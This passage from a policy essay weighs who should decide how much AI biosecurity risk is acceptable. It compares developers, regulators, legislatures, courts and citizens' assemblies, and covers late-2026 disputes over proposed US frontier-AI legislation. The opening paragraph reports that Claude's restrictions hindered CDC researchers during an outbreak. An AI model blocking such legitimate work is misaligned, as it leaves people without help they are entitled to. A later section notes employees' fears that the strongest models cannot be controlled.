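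A regulator that followed them would have to show that its restriction reduces the risk, which may be difficult if an equally capable open-weight model is available. It would choose vetted access over withholding a model if both gave the same protection. It could compensate patients in kind by paying for other research on the diseases that the restriction affects most. It would also need an appeals process fast enough for the illness in question. Researchers in the middle of an outbreak, like those at the CDC whom Claude's restrictions hindered, would need someone who can lift a block the same day.

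## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Granting appeals and setting a limit on risk both require someone with the authority to do so. Whoever chooses what to measure holds some of that authority, and usually makes that choice long before any vote.

### Choosing what to count

Fischhoff told the 2014 symposium that the terms of any analysis favour some interests over others. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, his measures of the risk of death included deaths, years of life lost and each exposed person's probability of dying early. In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a government can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would leave a risk of a worldwide epidemic that mostly kills old people, and the second would leave a risk of an attack that mostly kills young adults in a city of a million people.

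| Measure | Risk left by the first safeguard | Risk left by the second | Better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 40 | Second |
| Yearly chance of death for each exposed person | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 25,000 | First |
| Years of life lost a year | 1,000 (10 per death) | 1,600 (40 per death) | First |

An analyst who reports only expected deaths has in effect picked the second safeguard, and the officials who read the report may not notice that anyone made a choice.

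Someone also has to decide whose deaths to count. Fischhoff asked how an American analysis should weigh costs and benefits that fall on the rest of the world. In the release example, the unrestricted model added 22,500 expected deaths a year. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an agency that counted only American deaths would count about 900. If half the patients saved by the model's drugs were American, the agency would count half the benefit but only about 4% of the harm.

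People also differ about which benefits matter most. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the meeting that some people may value the advance of knowledge more than its use in preparing vaccines.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | Incentives | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about its models, less about attackers | Revenue, competition, reputation | Its board and shareholders |
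| Expert body | The science | Standing in the field, sometimes research funding | Whoever appointed it |
| Regulator | What companies disclose, plus its own tests and intelligence | Avoiding blame, especially for visible disasters | Ministers, the legislature and the courts |
| Legislature | Little technical detail, more about what voters want | Re-election, donors | Voters in one country |
| Court | What the parties prove about one case | Little direct stake in the result | Higher courts |
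| International body | Evidence pooled from many countries | Keeping its members on board | Member governments |

The bird flu papers show the limits of experts' authority, even on a technical subject. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts that the US biosecurity board at first unanimously recommended leaving out the exact mutations, then reversed itself and supported publication with revisions. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, still thought the risk was too high. The members could use virology to work out what the mutations did, but not to decide how much scientific openness is worth.

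The article draws the same lesson from 1974, when biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA and then met at Asilomar in California to write their own guidelines. Admirers treat Asilomar as a model of responsibility, while critics say the scientists kept the public out to avoid government oversight. Both can be right, since a careful group can still lack the standing to decide for everyone else.

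In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

A regulator can combine expertise with legal power if the legislature gives it enough of both. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal for a US government agency to test every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would leave the decision with the company. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

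Legislatures have the best claim to set the limit because voters can remove their members, but they act slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US House had one week to act before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, and that its speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed. Legislators can instead delegate the decision. One bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a suspension, and the president, who appoints the secretary, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

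A Senate bill from September 2025 keeps more of the power in Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That makes the rule more accountable but harder to update, which is a serious drawback if a small model trained on biological data turns out to be dangerous.

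Courts usually decide whether a risk was acceptable after it has caused harm. A jury that finds a developer careless has in effect ruled that it took too much risk, and other developers learn from the ruling what to expect. This works well for harms common enough to produce many cases, but the first case about an epidemic would come too late to prevent it.

International bodies come closest to representing everyone an epidemic could reach, but they have the least power. A 40-member United Nations panel has warned that a few countries and companies hold most of AI's capacity and profits, and that many developing countries are effectively excluded, according to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*. The panel can advise those countries and companies, but it can't block the release of a model.

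The developer knows the most about the risk but has the weakest claim to choose for other people. A legislature has a much stronger claim but knows much less, so it makes sense to divide the work. Developers can supply evidence, independent assessors can check it, a legislature can set the limit, and a regulator can apply it to each model. Some agreement between countries is also needed, because decisions made in Washington affect people who can't vote there, such as a farmer in Malawi.

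### When one company estimates both sides

Suppose a release would save 3,000 lives a year and cause 5,000 deaths. A developer that overestimates the benefit by 30% and underestimates the risk by 30% will compare 3,900 lives with 3,500 deaths and go ahead. Neither error would be enough alone, because 3,900 is less than 5,000 and 3,000 is less than 3,500. Righetti's range for yearly deaths is so wide that an honest analyst could easily be 30% too optimistic without noticing. Having different people make the two estimates would help, provided they don't share an interest in the release.

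Publishing more doesn't remove the conflict. Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation run to hundreds of pages. But as Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the company's chief executive concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and has a separate policy that it treats as its real one.

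The financial stakes have grown too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up money for safety, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required giving up the product.

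### Three ways to involve the public

Monica Schoch-Spana, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, told the 2014 symposium that officials can engage the public in three ways. In communication, officials inform people without necessarily wanting a response. In consultation, they ask for opinions through surveys, focus groups or comment periods, then weigh the answers along with other considerations. In collaboration, officials and citizens discuss the problem together, and either side may change its mind.

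Anthropic's Risk Reports are a form of communication that lets outsiders criticise a decision, usually after the company has made it. Collaboration with the public would suit choosing how to measure harm, because people don't need to know virology to say whether deaths or lost years of life matter more to them. Fischhoff advised involving people early, when their concerns are easier to accommodate.

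Schoch-Spana also asked who counts as the public. For gain-of-function research, she included the towns that host laboratories, the taxpayers who fund them, and anyone in the world who could fall ill. She cited research on the 2009 flu pandemic suggesting that racial and ethnic minorities in the United States were more exposed to the virus, more likely to have illnesses that made it dangerous, and less able to get vaccines and treatment. A consultation that mostly reached healthy, well-insured people would miss the people at greatest risk.

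Citizens' assemblies are the most developed form of collaboration. Organisers choose people at random, give them time and expert advice, and ask for recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 people from all 27 EU countries, which discussed AI among many subjects. After three sessions over three months, the panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, so it remains free to reject them.

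The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. A 2009 consultation on climate policy, which Schoch-Spana mentioned, took place in 38 countries at once and is a partial precedent. But a global assembly of 150 people chosen at random would have about a one-in-three chance of including anyone from Malawi. A larger assembly, or one that reserved places for the worst-protected countries, would represent those countries better. Any global assembly would also need some government to act on its conclusions.

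### What surveys have found

A survey is cheaper and reaches more people, but the answers can be hard to turn into a risk limit. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It puts the risk of death from flying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Expert assessments of the risk from AI were at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this to five airliners crashing every day.

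The survey is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but much weaker evidence about which releases they would allow, because "as safe as aviation" can mean very different things. If it means no more than 150 deaths a year, the safeguarded release in the earlier example fails, with 2,250. If it means that each chatbot use may carry the same risk as a flight, and people use the chatbot a billion times a day, the limit is about 12,000 deaths a year and the release passes. The percentage also doesn't show how much medical progress people would give up to reach either limit.

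Americans seem less opposed to AI than one might expect from the Australian figure. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create it. On average, respondents wanted 57% of the policy debate to focus on science and 42% on the public's values, a large share for values considering how little space they get in company safety frameworks.

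Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, and that respondents to one survey trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry. The public may therefore prefer experts to companies as assessors of risk, but that doesn't mean people want experts to decide for everyone how much risk to take.

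### Can the public judge a rare catastrophe?

Critics of public involvement say that most people can't reason about very small probabilities. They have a point, because people's reactions depend heavily on how a risk is presented. The safeguarded release adds a 0.09% chance of an epidemic each year, or about 7% over an 80-year life. Many people who would dismiss the first figure would worry about the second.

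Fischhoff replied to this criticism at the symposium that the evidence doesn't support dismissing the public as incompetent. He thought that when people seem to ignore evidence, it is often because nobody has presented it credibly. He also suggested that people who seem to demand zero risk may have only the precautionary principle to argue with, because they can't match the money, analysts and finished proposal that a project's backers bring. An assembly with its own advisers would give such people other options.

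Experts also find rare risks difficult to estimate, and Righetti's reviewers disagreed widely. Citizens can say how much protection they would want if the probability were 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and assessors can work out which figure is closest.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

A full explanation of why a model is dangerous could help an attacker. The New Atlantis mentions a report that a foreign government considered one of the bird flu papers too risky to send by post or email. The 2025 Senate bill would similarly make some government tests of AI models classified.

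Citizens deciding how much risk to accept mostly need to know the size of the risk, how uncertain it is and what society would have to give up to reduce it. They can learn all of this without seeing the dangerous details. Assessors with security clearance could examine those details and publish their estimate, along with any disagreement among themselves.

When the evidence behind a risk estimate is withheld, the public has to rely on assessors whose work it can't check. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing mistakes and commercial information as easily as dangerous biology. A second group of cleared assessors, chosen by the legislature instead of the agency or the developer, could review both the estimate and the reasons for withholding evidence.

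### The dispute in late 2026

The argument over who should decide became unusually public in autumn 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe. Amodei rejected a general pause.

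David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 200% at one earning $10 million.

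That objection is weaker against the draft bill that Anthropic had already sent to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds protect small companies, but they could exempt a small developer whose model poses a serious biosecurity risk.

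A better reason to worry about capture is that a developer, Anthropic, wrote the proposed test for blocking a model. Its draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a short list of causes that includes biological weapons. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' summary of the draft mentions no probability, so a judge might have to decide whether a 0.09% chance of an epidemic is too much.

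The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. In the November essay, by contrast, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Sacks would leave more of the decision to the companies. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of product-liability suits already gave them reason to be careful. He also questioned the independence of METR, the testing organisation that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators should disclose such ties whether or not he is right about METR, and government testers would avoid some of them.

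Amodei agrees that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have complied with regulations, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. This seems right for biological attacks, because a court could do little after an epidemic. Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the companies altogether. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, and promoted his bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

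Companies are also divided internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and they worried mostly about controlling the models, not about biological misuse. Still, they had information that regulators and the public lack. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Casar said Americans should hear from these employees directly. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

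Mills also reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would reduce the number of people who could misuse them, but it would exempt them from any law that applies only at release. Amodei's proposal would require a risk assessment before internal use too. Without such a rule, the decision would stay with the executives whose judgement some of their staff doubt.
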